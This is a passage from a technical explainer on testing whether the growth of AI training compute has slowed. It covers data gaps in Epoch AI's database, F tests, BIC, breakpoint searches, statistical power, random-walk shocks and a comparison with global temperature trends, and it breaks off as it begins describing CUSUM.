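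Epoch AI and the Commission both count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Epoch AI estimates that lower-precision formats have improved efficiency eightfold in ten years, or about 1.23x a year. If analysts gave lower-precision operations proportionally less weight, compute growth of 4x a year would become roughly 3.2x. Either method is valid as long as a series uses the same one throughout.

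### Missing, late and revised entries

In November 2026, Epoch AI had compute figures for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database. Some of the missing figures are for old or obscure models, but frontier developers have also become more secretive, and there are hardly any estimates for the largest models of 2026. For 2023, Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models but knew the compute of only 44. The number with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021, and Epoch AI attributes this mostly to poor coverage rather than to fewer models.

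The effect on the trend depends on which models are missing. If the largest are absent, the end of a frontier series will be too low. This distorts estimates of recent growth, which are of most interest, more than the long-run trend. In the previous section's example, 25 models are evenly spaced over five years and true growth is 5x a year. If missing models make the last five points too low by a factor of two, the five-year fit drops only to 4.4x, but comparing the last year with the one before gives 2.5x.

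Delays in adding models tend to bias the average of all notable models upward. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months, and a small model may take years to get enough citations to count as notable. Suppose a year's 40 notable models consist of 20 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 20 at 10²³. Their average on a logarithmic scale is 10²⁴. If only five of the small ones are in the database so far, the average is 10²⁴·⁶, which is four times too high. That error would hide a fall in growth from 5x to 1.25x a year until the other 15 were added.

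Revisions can also change the data for earlier years. If Epoch AI raises its estimate for an old model, a later model may lose its place in the top 10. In its 2024 review, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.1x a year since 2010. By September 2025, the figure on its website was 4.4x. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the headline numbers don't show how much of it came from new models rather than additions or corrections to earlier years. Epoch AI's changelog lists changes to the documentation, not to individual entries.

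### How to keep a series comparable

Analysts should decide which models to include and which computation counts as training before they look at the latest data, then apply both definitions to the whole period. If they change a definition, they can publish results under both the old and new versions. Epoch AI did this in 2024, so its 3.7x and 5.3x figures are comparable.

Epoch AI's downloadable database changes daily, so anyone who wants to reproduce a result must save the version it came from. DataHub, a site that hosts public datasets, has a copy dated March 19, 2026. With several dated copies, an analyst can compare years at the same stage of completeness, such as 2025 as it appeared in January 2026 and 2026 as it appeared in January 2027. This removes the bias from late entry as long as the delays stay about the same. Later copies of the same year's data can then show how much the results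 usually change.

For each missing model, the analyst can estimate the lowest and highest plausible compute and refit the trend with both. The developer's available chips and the longest likely training run give an upper limit. The lower limit is harder to estimate because a new model can use less compute than the developer's previous one, as GPT-5 did.

Suppose the last two of the 25 models in the earlier example are missing, and the other 23 lie exactly on a trend of 5x a year. If the missing two could each be anywhere from a tenth to three times the trend value, the fitted growth rate lies between 4.1x and 5.5x. That range includes 5x, so we could not conclude from these data that growth had slowed.

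## Statistical tests for a change in the growth rate

Testing for a slowdown means fitting at least two models to the same data, one in which the growth factor is constant and one in which it changes. An extra parameter never makes the best fit worse, so the second model will usually fit slightly better even if growth is steady. The tests below check whether the improvement is larger than chance would normally produce.

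### Five models of a trend

Let y be the logarithm (base 10) of training compute and t the time in years, so that slopes are in OOM per year.

| Model | Equation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | The growth factor is always 10ᵇ |
| Kinked line | y = a + bt + d(t − k)₊ | The slope is b before the breakpoint k and b + d after it |
| Line with a jump | y = a + bt + c·1(t ≥ k) | The level shifts by c at time k, and the slope stays at b |
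| Quadratic | y = a + bt + qt² | The slope changes by 2q every year |
| Logistic curve | y = log₁₀ L − log₁₀(1 + 10^(−g(t − m))) | The slope starts near g and falls to zero as compute approaches the ceiling L, reaching half of L at time m |

The term (t − k)₊ equals t − k after the breakpoint k and zero before it, so the two lines meet there. The term 1(t ≥ k) is 1 from k onwards and 0 before. In a kinked line, deceleration means d is negative.

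In its 2024 review, Epoch AI fitted the straight line, the kinked line, a line that can jump and change slope at the same time, and a hyperbolic curve, whose growth keeps accelerating. None of these has a ceiling, so comparing them could show a change of slope but not whether growth was heading for a limit.

### The F test

Suppose that the largest training run of each year, relative to year 0, has the following values.

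| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOM | 0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

The usual way to fit a model is to minimise the sum of squared residuals (SSR), where a residual is the vertical distance between a data point and the fitted line. The best straight line has a slope of 0.60, or 3.9x a year, and an SSR of 0.2140. It lies above the data at both ends and below them in the middle, which suggests a bend. A line with a kink at year 4 has a slope of 0.70 (5.0x a year) before the kink and 0.44 (2.8x a year) after it, and its SSR is 0.0431.

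The F test compares the improvement with the noise that remains:

F = (SSR of line − SSR of kink) / (SSR of kink / (n − 3))

F = (0.2140 − 0.0431) / (0.0431 / 5) = 19.8

Here n is the number of data points, and the 3 is the number of values fitted (a, b and d). If the slope had never changed, F would exceed 6.6 only 5% of the time and 19.8 0.7% of the time. This looks like strong evidence of a slowdown.

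Suppose new information doubles the estimate for year 7, which adds 0.3 to the last value. A revision of this size would not be unusual, since even estimates that Epoch AI grades "Confident" can be off by a factor of three. F falls to 7.5, and growth after year 4 rises from 2.8x to 3.35x a year. The slowdown is then only barely significant at the 5% level.

The F table assumes that the errors are independent, follow a bell curve and have the same typical size throughout. The errors are not independent if shocks persist from year to year. Their typical size probably also varies in AI compute data, because estimates for recent frontier models are rougher. Casini and Perron (2018) warn in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, a review of the statistical literature, that a change in the size of the errors can severely distort tests for a change in slope.

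### BIC, cross-validation and the bootstrap

The F test needs one model to be a special case of the other, as a straight line is a kinked line with d = 0. It can't compare a kinked line with a logistic curve. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) can:

BIC = n ln(SSR / n) + p ln n

The first term falls as the fit improves. The second is a penalty for each of the p fitted numbers, which guards against choosing a model just because it is more flexible. Lower scores are better. For the original eight values, the best version of each model gives these results:

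| Model | Fitted numbers | SSR | BIC | Projected level in year 12 (year 0 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.214 | −24.8 | 22 million |
| Kink at year 4 | 4 | 0.043 | −33.5 | 2.3 million |
| Jump at year 3 | 4 | 0.087 | −27.8 | 6.0 million |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.053 | −33.9 | 180,000 |
| Logistic curve | 3 | 0.063 | −32.5 | 15,000 |

The kink and jump models each have four fitted numbers, counting the date k. In the best-fitting jump model, compute triples at year 3 on top of steady growth of 3.2x a year. A reader who saw only that model would conclude that there was a one-time surge and no slowdown.

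BIC clearly favours the three curves that bend after the middle years over the straight line, but the three curves' scores are within 1.4 of each other, and their projections for year 12 differ by a factor of about 150. The data can therefore show that growth has slowed, but not whether it will continue at 2.8x a year or stop almost immediately.

The BIC penalty is also weak in a short series. The kinked line has two more fitted parameters than the straight line, which adds 2 × ln 8 = 4.2 points to its BIC, but an F of only 3.4 is enough to offset this. If an analyst tries every breakpoint from year 1 to year 6, the largest F will exceed 3.4 at least one time in five even when the slope hasn't changed.

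Cross-validation tests a model on data not used to fit it. With eight points, an analyst can leave out each point in turn, fit the model to the other seven and predict the omitted one. The straight line typically misses by 0.24 OOM, a factor of 1.7, and the line with a kink at year 4 by 0.11 OOM, a factor of 1.3. This guards against choosing a model that fits the quirks of particular points. A proper test, though, must repeat the search for the breakpoint each time, because otherwise the omitted point has already influenced the choice of year 4.

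To cross-validate its trend fits, Epoch AI splits its data into ten groups and leaves out one group at a time. For Google DeepMind's largest models, the fits with a break in the trend had a better BIC but larger cross-validation errors, so Epoch AI kept the simple exponential. A low cross-validation error is only limited evidence that a fit will forecast well, because predicting year 3 when you know years 2 and 4 is much easier than predicting year 8.

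The bootstrap shows how much a result depends on a few data points. The analyst randomly draws a new sample of the same size from the original data, with some points repeated and others left out, then refits the trend. Epoch AI does this 1,000 times and takes its intervals from the spread of the results. When it allowed a kink in the trend for notable language models, the 90% interval for recent growth ran from 1.5x to more than 11,000x a year. The interval for the date of the kink extended to November 2023, six months before the end of the data, so in some samples a handful of language models probably determined the growth rate after the kink.

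To limit this problem, Epoch AI rules out any breakpoint that leaves fewer than ten models on one side. That rule would exclude every breakpoint in the eight-year example. The bootstrap would be unreliable there anyway, since about 2% of the samples would contain no value from after year 4. The bootstrap also can't correct an error shared by the whole dataset, such as the absence of the largest recent models.

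### Searching for the breakpoint

The example so far assumes that the analyst chose year 4 in advance, perhaps because of a known event. In practice, analysts usually try many dates and keep the one that fits best. The next table gives the F value for each possible breakpoint in the example.

| Breakpoint (year) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F with the original data | 2.1 | 2.9 | 12.2 | **19.8** | 8.3 | 5.7 |
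| F with the last value doubled | 2.2 | 2.3 | **8.7** | 7.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The ordinary cut-off of 6.6 is valid for a single breakpoint that the analyst chose before seeing the data. If growth is steady, each of the six tests has a 5% chance of exceeding the cut-off, so the chance that at least one does is higher than 5%.

The cut-off for F should be higher, somewhere between 10 and 17.8. A cut-off of 17.8 limits each of the six tests to a false-alarm rate of 5% / 6 = 0.83%, so the total can't exceed 5%. This is a little too strict, because neighbouring breakpoints tend to give false alarms together. A cut-off below 10 would be too lenient. By chance alone, the tests at year 1 and year 6 each give an F above 10 in 2.5% of series, and never both in the same series, so with a cut-off of 10 these two tests alone would give false alarms in 5% of series.

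The highest F for the original data exceeds even the stricter limit. Doubling the last value lowers it to 8.7, which is below that limit, and moves the best breakpoint from year 4 to year 3. An ordinary revision to one estimate therefore removes the evidence for a slowdown, but an analyst using the standard F table would still call the result significant.

The breakpoint exists only if the slope changes. When d = 0, the kinked line is straight and k has no effect on it, so standard theory, which assumes that every parameter has a definite value under both hypotheses, does not apply. According to Casini and Perron, Richard Quandt suggested in 1960 that researchers calculate the statistic for every date and use the largest value. But the distribution of that largest value was unknown, so researchers could not tell how large it had to be to be statistically significant.

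Robert Davies published one answer in 1987, an upper limit on the probability that the largest statistic exceeds a given value when there is no change. The limit is the ordinary probability for a single date plus a term that is larger when the statistic varies more from date to date. *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative* (Davies, 2002) extended the approach to linear models in which the size of the noise is unknown, as in the example.

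Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, instead worked out the distribution that the largest statistic approaches as the series gets longer. A correction by Andrews (2003) gives more accurate cut-offs from 100,000 simulations. For one changing coefficient at the 5% level, they are:

| Dates searched | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| Only the midpoint | 3.79 |
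| All but the first and last 15% of the series | 8.68 |
| All but the first and last 5% | 9.71 |

Searching therefore more than doubles the evidence required, and a wider search requires even more. These tests can easily go wrong. Some of the cut-offs for eight changing coefficients in the original table were too low, so a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 8.4% of the time.

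Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the theory to several breaks. One of their methods tests whether adding another break significantly improves the fit. Another, the double maximum test, compares no breaks with any number up to a chosen limit, usually five. It is useful if growth pauses and then resumes at its old rate, because, as Casini and Perron point out, a test for a single break can easily miss changes in which the first and last periods are alike.

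The cut-offs from Andrews and from Bai and Perron are for long series. In the eight-year example, Andrews's cut-off of 8.68 would make the slowdown in the revised series (F = 8.7) statistically significant, but the correct cut-off is at least 10. In a 1995 working-paper version by Bai and Perron, the assumptions behind the critical values also exclude explanatory variables that trend upward, and the explanatory variable in a growth trend is time. The tables are therefore only a rough guide for compute data, even when there are many models.

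Simulation is a safer way to set the cut-off. The analyst creates thousands of artificial series with a constant slope and realistic noise, searches each for its best breakpoint, and records the largest F-statistic. The cut-off is the value that only 5% of these statistics exceed. Casini and Perron suggest a bootstrap of this general kind when the standard tables are inaccurate. The simulation accounts for the length of the series and the range of dates searched, but the analyst still has to choose a realistic model of the noise.

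Dating a slowdown is often harder than detecting it. Casini and Perron report that, when a break is small, the usual confidence intervals for its date contain the true date less often than they should. Another method produces intervals that contain the true date as often as they should, but these can be very wide and sometimes cover the whole series.

### Choosing the start date and testing many series

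The choice of where to begin can matter as much as the choice of breakpoint. Here is the example again, with a kink at year 4 and different starting years:

| First year included | F | Ordinary 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 10.1 |

An analyst could start at year 0 to find a slowdown or at year 2 to avoid finding one, and could easily defend either choice afterwards. The start date should therefore be chosen for a reason that doesn't depend on the result. For example, Epoch AI began its language-model series in June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, partly because it had only 21 compute estimates for earlier notable language models. Analysts can also publish results for several start dates to show whether the conclusion changes.

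Testing many series creates the same problem. If an analyst tests ten unrelated quantities that are all growing steadily, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false slowdown is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. Testing each at the 0.5% level would keep that chance below 5%, but would make real slowdowns harder to detect.

The series in this field are related. Compute depends on model size, so a slowdown in both may be a single event. Epoch AI's 16 versions of the frontier, from the top 5 models to the top 20, share many models, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 16 independent datasets.

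### Why it is hard to see a ceiling coming

The logistic curve in the example has a ceiling only 20% above the year-7 value. It would be unwise to believe it. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why such estimates usually fail. If C is the quantity and L its ceiling, logistic growth follows the equation

growth rate of C = r(1 − C/L)

where r is the initial rate. While C is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1, which is why the early part of the curve looks exponential. Early data can therefore give a good estimate of r, but they contain very little information about L.

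A logistic curve is below the exponential it started from by the fraction C/L, current compute divided by the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% lower, which is too little to detect. At 10% it is 10% lower, or 0.05 OOM, and at 50% it is 50% lower, or 0.30 OOM, which is the standard deviation of a single "Confident" compute estimate. If initial growth is 5x a year, going from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes only about 16 months, so compute could be halfway to its ceiling one model generation after the trend looked normal.

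More accurate data wouldn't always help. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve that is perfectly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and then bends. Before that point, even unlimited exact measurements would fit every possible higher ceiling equally well. An analyst who assumes a logistic curve will still get an estimate of the ceiling, but that estimate comes from the assumed shape.

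They also tested a favourable case, in which the true curve was logistic with a ceiling of 1. They took five slightly noisy measurements from before the midpoint, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. Both averages are close to the true ceiling, but the method allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, and they warn that any single estimate is far less certain than the average.

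Sandberg and colleagues find that S-curves fitted to early data generally place the midpoint too close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. The geologist M. King Hubbert used a related method in 1956 to forecast that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have since predicted an imminent peak many times, but production kept rising. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower limit, unless strong resistance to growth sets in early, in which case it is an upper limit.

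A visible bend doesn't settle the matter either. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied this problem during the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. In their model, people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. Infections initially grow exponentially, then the curve bends as confinement takes effect, and finally it settles into a second exponential with the daily rate

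βp/(p + q) − s

where β is the rate of transmission and s the rate at which infected people recover or die. If the result is negative, the epidemic peaks and declines. If it is positive, the epidemic keeps growing, only more slowly. With typical values from their fit to the Spanish data, it is +0.022, which means that the doubling time rises from less than two days to about a month. The curve bends in both cases, so the bend doesn't reveal which one is under way.

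Castro and colleagues fitted the model to cases reported up to March 29, 2020, about two weeks after Spain's lockdown began. The model matched the past data well but gave only a 26% chance that the existing measures would produce a peak. Cases peaked around April 18. The forecast may still have been reasonable, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on March 30, which could have changed the outcome. But the data up to March 29 were compatible with both a peak and continued exponential growth.

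They then repeated the exercise with artificial data without noise or gaps. The possible paths still spread out quickly after the last observation, and adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range. Training compute grows for different reasons than an epidemic does, but a bend in its trend is just as ambiguous, because growth could be settling at a lower rate or approaching a limit.

Outside knowledge can help distinguish the two. A disease can't infect more people than there are in the population, so epidemiologists have an upper limit that doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. For training compute, such limits would have to come from the supply of chips and electricity and from how much developers can afford to spend.

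## How many years of data a test needs

A test can miss a real slowdown if the data are too few or too scattered. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. For a change in growth rate, power depends mainly on how precisely the data determine the rate before and after the change.

### The standard error of a slope

The earlier formula for the standard error of a slope divides the scatter by √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². If n models are evenly spread over T years, their dates have a variance of T²/12. The sum is then about nT²/12, which gives:

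standard error ≈ s × √(12/n) / T

Here s is the total scatter around the trend, including estimation error. If developers release r models a year, n = rT, and the standard error is s × √(12/r) / T¹·⁵. Doubling the number of models per year therefore divides the standard error by only 1.4, while doubling the number of years divides it by 2.8, because extra years add models and also spread them over a longer period.

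### Detecting a fall from 5x to 3x

Suppose growth falls from 5x to 3x a year, which lowers the slope by 0.22 OOM per year. Suppose also that the scatter is 0.3 OOM, developers release six independent frontier models a year, and we have five years of data from before the break. The analyst knows the date of the break and tests only once.

The old slope has a standard error of 0.3 × √(12/30) / 5 = 0.038. Two years after the break, the new slope is estimated from 12 models and has a standard error of 0.3 × √(12/12) / 2 = 0.15. The standard error of the difference is √(0.15² + 0.038²) = 0.155, so the fall in slope is 1.4 standard errors, and a test at the 5% level needs about 2. After three years, the fall is 2.5 standard errors.

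This calculation fits a separate line to each period. If the two lines must meet at the break, the standard error of the change is

s × √(3/r) × (1/A + 1/B)¹·⁵

where A and B are the numbers of years before and after the break. If the analyst also knew the old trend exactly, the 1/A term would disappear. The table shows the size of the fall in standard errors under each assumption.

| Years since the break | Separate lines | Lines that meet | Lines that meet, old trend known exactly |
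|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 11.7 |

The last column is too optimistic, since five years of data don't determine the old trend exactly. Forcing the lines to meet can also make a one-time drop look like slower growth. Suppose compute halves once at the break and then grows 5x a year as before. Two years later, an analyst who knows the old trend and assumes there was no jump will estimate that growth has fallen to 3x a year.

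For lines that meet, the power is 13% after one year, 43% after two, 77% after three and 93% after four. It reaches 80% when the change is 2.8 standard errors, which takes 3.1 years. We can also turn this around and ask how far growth would have to fall from 5x for the test to have 80% power:

| Years since the break | Growth would have to fall to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8x |
| 2 | 2.2x |
| 3 | 2.9x |
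| 5 | 3.5x |

With one year of data, the test reliably detects a slowdown only if new models are getting smaller. Detecting a fall in growth from 5x to 4x would take about ten years.

The assumed scatter of 0.3 OOM may be too low. When Epoch AI cross-validated its 2024 trend fits for the ten largest models, the mean squared error was about 0.5. Epoch AI doesn't give the units, but the width of its intervals suggests base-10 logarithms, so a typical error would be √0.5 ≈ 0.7 OOM. With that much scatter, a test would need more than ten years of data to detect the fall to 3x with 80% power. The fits go back to 2010, though, and recent models may be closer to their trend.

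### Models are not independent

The calculation also assumes that each model provides new information. But a few companies train most of the largest models, often on the same chips. A new generation of chips can let several of them train larger models within months of each other, and a delay in its release can hold them all back. Models from one company may also share a data centre and a budget. Estimation errors can be related too, for example if an analyst assumes the same wrong utilisation for every model trained on a particular chip.

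If m models from the same period have a correlation of ρ between their deviations from the trend, the effective number of models is:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With six models a year and a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 3.5, so the six models provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The time needed to detect a fall from 5x to 3x with 80% power rises from 3.1 years to about 7. If an analyst treats the models as independent, the true standard error is 1.9 times the calculated one, and a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 30%.

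This problem arises when models released at about the same time deviate from the trend in the same way. But if one company's models are always twice as large as its rivals', and it releases them evenly over the whole period, the slope is unaffected.

Looking at only one company avoids some of these differences but leaves very few models. Epoch AI found that the compute of OpenAI's flagship GPT models had grown 10.9x a year. The 90% interval was wide, from 4.0x to 62.6x, because there were only five models.

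### If shocks are permanent

So far, the trend has been a fixed line. A model can be above or below it, but this has no effect on later models. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare this assumption with a random walk with drift, in which every shock is permanent:

fixed trend: yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

random walk with drift: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the quantity, μ is its average growth per year, and eₜ and nₜ are random. After a bad year, a series with a fixed trend returns to that trend, while a random walk continues from its new, lower level.

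The best estimate of μ in a random walk is the average yearly change, which is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years. The values in between cancel out. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of K, the estimate has a standard error of K/√m after m years. The standard error of the change in growth between a period of A years and a later period of B years is therefore K × √(1/A + 1/B).

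Suppose K is 0.25 OOM. The next table shows the same fall from 5x to 3x, again in standard errors, with five years of earlier data. The fixed-trend column assumes that the models are independent and that the lines meet.

| Years since the break | Fixed trend | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 8.4 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 11.7 | 2.0 |

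With a random walk, the five years before the break contain only five yearly shocks, so the old growth rate has a standard error of 0.25/√5 = 0.11, which later data can't reduce. Even with unlimited data after the break, the fall in the growth rate would be no more than about two standard errors, and the test would miss the slowdown about half the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 20 years of data on each side of the break.

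Including more models per year would not help either, because we would only be measuring the same yearly shocks more accurately. Monthly or quarterly data have the same limitation.

Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk model predicted technology costs better on average than a fixed trend did, especially over short periods. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on six years of cost data and looking up to 20 years ahead, and compared them with what happened. The errors grew with time roughly as expected under a random walk, but the squared errors were about twice as large as a simple random walk would produce. They could match the errors by assuming that a shock in one year tends to continue into the next. In the compute example, the same assumption would lower the limit from 2.0 standard errors to about 1.5.

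It is unclear how well this applies to training compute, which is a quantity rather than a cost. Farmer and Lafond suspect that production figures depart from exponential growth more systematically than costs do. The number of years needed also depends heavily on the size of the shocks. Farmer and Lafond measured yearly shocks of about 0.10 OOM for transistor costs and 0.17 OOM for memory chips. If K were 0.10 for compute, the fall from 5x to 3x would reach three standard errors in three years.

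However, technologies that improved faster had larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this relationship, and extending them to something that grows 5x a year would give shocks of 0.3 to 0.5 OOM. That goes well beyond their data, because on a logarithmic scale compute grows nearly twice as fast as the cost of their fastest-improving technology fell.

Training compute probably has both temporary and permanent shocks. A mistaken estimate or an unusually small model need not affect the next one. But if a data centre opens a year late and the company expands from there at its usual rate, the delay is permanent.

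### Tests that allow for either kind of shock

Analysts can't easily tell from a short series whether its shocks are permanent. Farmer and Lafond considered most of their series, many of which had only 15 or 20 points, much too short for the usual tests. In *Testing for Shifts in Trend with an Integrated or Stationary Noise Component*, Perron and Yabu (2005) designed a test for a change in trend that doesn't require the analyst to know whether shocks are permanent.

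The test estimates how much of each deviation from the trend carries over to the next period:

uₜ = αuₜ₋₁ + eₜ

If α is 0, deviations disappear immediately. If it is 1, they are permanent. Kejriwal and Perron, in *A sequential procedure to determine the number of breaks in trend*, describe the steps:

1. Fit a trend with a break, and estimate α from the deviations, with a correction because such estimates tend to be too low.
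2. If the estimate is close enough to 1, set it to exactly 1.
3. Subtract α times the previous value from each value, which removes the estimated carry-over. Treat the trend terms in the same way and fit the model again.
4. Test whether the slope changes.

When the date of the break is known, the same cut-off works for both kinds of shock. When it is unknown, the test combines the results for all possible dates in a way that gives nearly equal cut-offs for the two kinds of shock, and the analyst uses the larger one. Perron and Yabu found that the test was often almost as powerful as it would be if the analyst knew α. But knowing α doesn't remove the limit in the random-walk example, so this test can't either.

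The cut-offs also come from theory about long series. Kejriwal and Perron extended the test to several breaks and tried it on simulated data, but their shortest series had 120 observations. In those series, the slope changed halfway through by half the standard deviation of a single shock. The procedure found no break in 32% of runs when shocks were permanent, but found at least one in every run when α was 0.5. With 240 observations and permanent shocks, it found none in 6% of runs.

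An annual compute series may have only eight observations. In those simulations, the rule in step 2 sets α to 1 if the estimate is within 1/√n of 1. The cutoff is therefore about 0.91 for 120 observations, but 0.65 for eight. An estimate from eight observations is so imprecise that the rule would often treat a series with a true α of 0.5 as a random walk, and the test would lose much of its power.

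Ten years of monthly data would provide 120 observations, but both the shocks and the change in slope would be smaller each month. If K is 0.25 OOM a year, a fall in growth from 5x to 3x a year changes the monthly slope by a quarter of the standard deviation of a monthly shock, which is half as large as the change in the simulations.

### The same problem in global temperature

Climate scientists have had a similar argument about whether the trend in global temperature has changed, and they have a much longer series of data. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) studied four records of global surface temperature up to 2023. Three begin in 1850 and one in 1880. They fitted straight lines with different numbers of breaks and allowed each year's deviation from the line to depend on the previous year's. The best fits had one break,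 between 1963 and 1973, and none after that.

The same kind of analysis of the HadCRUT temperature record, but without the dependence between years, produced additional breaks around 2000 and 2012. The deviations from that fit were strongly correlated, so the extra breaks were not valid evidence of a change.

Beaulieu and colleagues then looked more closely at HadCRUT from 1970 onwards. The strongest candidate for a break was 2012, when the warming rate rose by 53%, from 0.019°C to 0.029°C a year. This increase was 1.5 standard errors. The cut-off for significance would have been 2.0 if the break date had been chosen in advance. Because the date was unknown, they simulated 100,000 series with no change and obtained a cut-off of 3.1. The warming rate would have had to rise by 107% to reach it.

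The smallest detectable increase depends on when the change began and when the data end:

| Start of faster warming | Data up to | Smallest detectable increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2024 | 67% |
| 2010 | 2024 | 84% |
| 2010 | 2030 | 58% |
| 2010 | 2040 | 39% |
| 2015 | 2024 | 133% |

These are the increases at which an estimate just becomes significant. The test would detect a true increase of exactly that size only about half the time, so 80% power would require a larger increase.

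A fall from 5x to 3x a year lowers the slope of compute by 32%, less than any of the changes in the table. But the compute trend is much steeper relative to its noise. The typical deviation in the temperature record is about 0.1°C, or five years of warming. A scatter of 0.3 OOM in compute is about five months of growth at 5x a year, and even 0.7 OOM is only one year. So if the shocks are not permanent, a few years of compute data could in principle reveal a change in slope that decades of temperature data can't.

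Reducing the noise can also help more than waiting. In *Global warming has accelerated significantly*, Foster and Rahmstorf (2026) removed the estimated effects of known natural influences on temperature, then found a statistically significant increase in the warming rate. According to Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says*, they used the same statistical method as Beaulieu, who had not removed these influences. But Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, told Live Science for *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* that he was less sure that warming had accelerated.

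### What "not significant" means

Beaulieu and colleagues say that their result doesn't rule out a change in the warming rate. Likewise, if a test finds no significant change in the growth of compute, the data could plausibly have come from steady growth, but the growth rate may still have changed.

The original compute example assumes a fixed trend, independent models and lines that meet. If growth falls from 5x to 3x, the test still has a 57% chance of finding nothing significant two years later. If growth stays at 5x, that chance is 95%. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should therefore respond to a nonsignificant result at two years by lowering the probability of a slowdown only from 50% to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.95) = 38%. After four years, the test would miss the slowdown only 7% of the time, so a nonsignificant result would lower the probability from 50%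 to 7%.

A confidence interval is more informative than a statement of whether the result is significant. If the old growth rate is taken as 5x and the estimate after two years is exactly 3x, the 95% interval for the new rate runs from about 1.7x to 5.3x. The result is not significant because the interval includes 5x, but the interval also includes rates far below 3x. To conclude that growth has not fallen to 3x, an analyst would need an interval that lies entirely above 3x.

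In its 2024 review, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.4x a year since February 2022, and took this as a sign that the earlier trend of about 4x a year had held. But the 90% interval ran from 1.5x to 11.8x, so the estimate was also compatible with growth having slowed to 2x a year or risen to 8x.

When a test has low power, even a correct finding of a slowdown can exaggerate its size. One year after the fall to 3x, an estimate would have to be 1.4x or lower to count as a significant slowdown, which is far below the true 3x.

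## Judging new data as they arrive

The tests so far use a finished series. For an earlier warning, an analyst can write down a forecast before the data arrive and check each new model against it. The forecast can't supply information the data lack, but it stops the analyst from choosing the start date, breakpoint or set of models after seeing the result.

### Scoring each model against a forecast

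The forecast has to be a range, because even on a steady trend some models come out low. For a straight line fitted to n models, the prediction interval for a new model released at time t₀ is

ŷ ± c × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here ŷ is the trend's value at t₀ in OOM, s is the scatter, and c sets the coverage (about 1.7 for a 90% interval with 30 models). Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter, 1/n for uncertainty in the trend's level, and the last term for uncertainty in its slope, which matters more the further ahead we forecast.

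The previous section's example had 30 independent models over five years, growth of 5x a year and a scatter of 0.3 OOM. One year after the fit ends, the 90% interval is ±0.57 OOM, or from 27% of the trend value to 3.7 times it. If growth fell to 3x on the day the fit ended, a typical model a year later would be at 60% of the trend value, well inside the interval. A model released then would have a 15% chance of falling below the lower limit, compared with 5% if growth had stayed at 5x. Developers release six models a year in this example, so even if growth stays at 5x, at least one model will fall below the limit in about one year in four.

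Several models below forecast are better evidence of a slowdown than one. In the second year after the fall to 3x, a typical model is 1.0 standard errors below its forecast, but the average of that year's six models is 1.6 standard errors below. That gap would be 2.7 standard errors if we knew the old trend exactly. If the fitted line is slightly too high, every new model looks low, and adding more new models doesn't remove that error.

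A simple count of models below the line has the same problem. If growth has not slowed, the chance that six in a row fall below it seems to be 1 in 64, or 1.6%, but allowing for error in the line raises this to roughly 6% in the second year. If growth has fallen to 3x, the chance is about 43%. Six in a row therefore favours a slowdown by about 7 to 1, compared with only 1.7 to 1 for a single model.

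If shocks are permanent, a run of models below the old trend line is weaker evidence of a slowdown, because one bad year puts all later models below the line even if growth has fully recovered. For a random walk with yearly shocks of size K, the standard error of a forecast h years ahead, based on m years of data, is K√(h + h²/m). With K = 0.25 OOM and five years of data, the standard error five years ahead is 0.79 OOM, compared with 0.42 OOM for the fixed trend. An analyst who suspects permanent shocks should judge new data by the growth since last year instead of the distance from the old line.

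### Adding up the errors

Small shortfalls that never leave the interval can still add up. Brown, Durbin and Evans (1975), in *Techniques for Testing the Constancy of Regression Relationships over Time*, proposed tracking their cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

1. Fit the trend to the first few models and forecast the next one.
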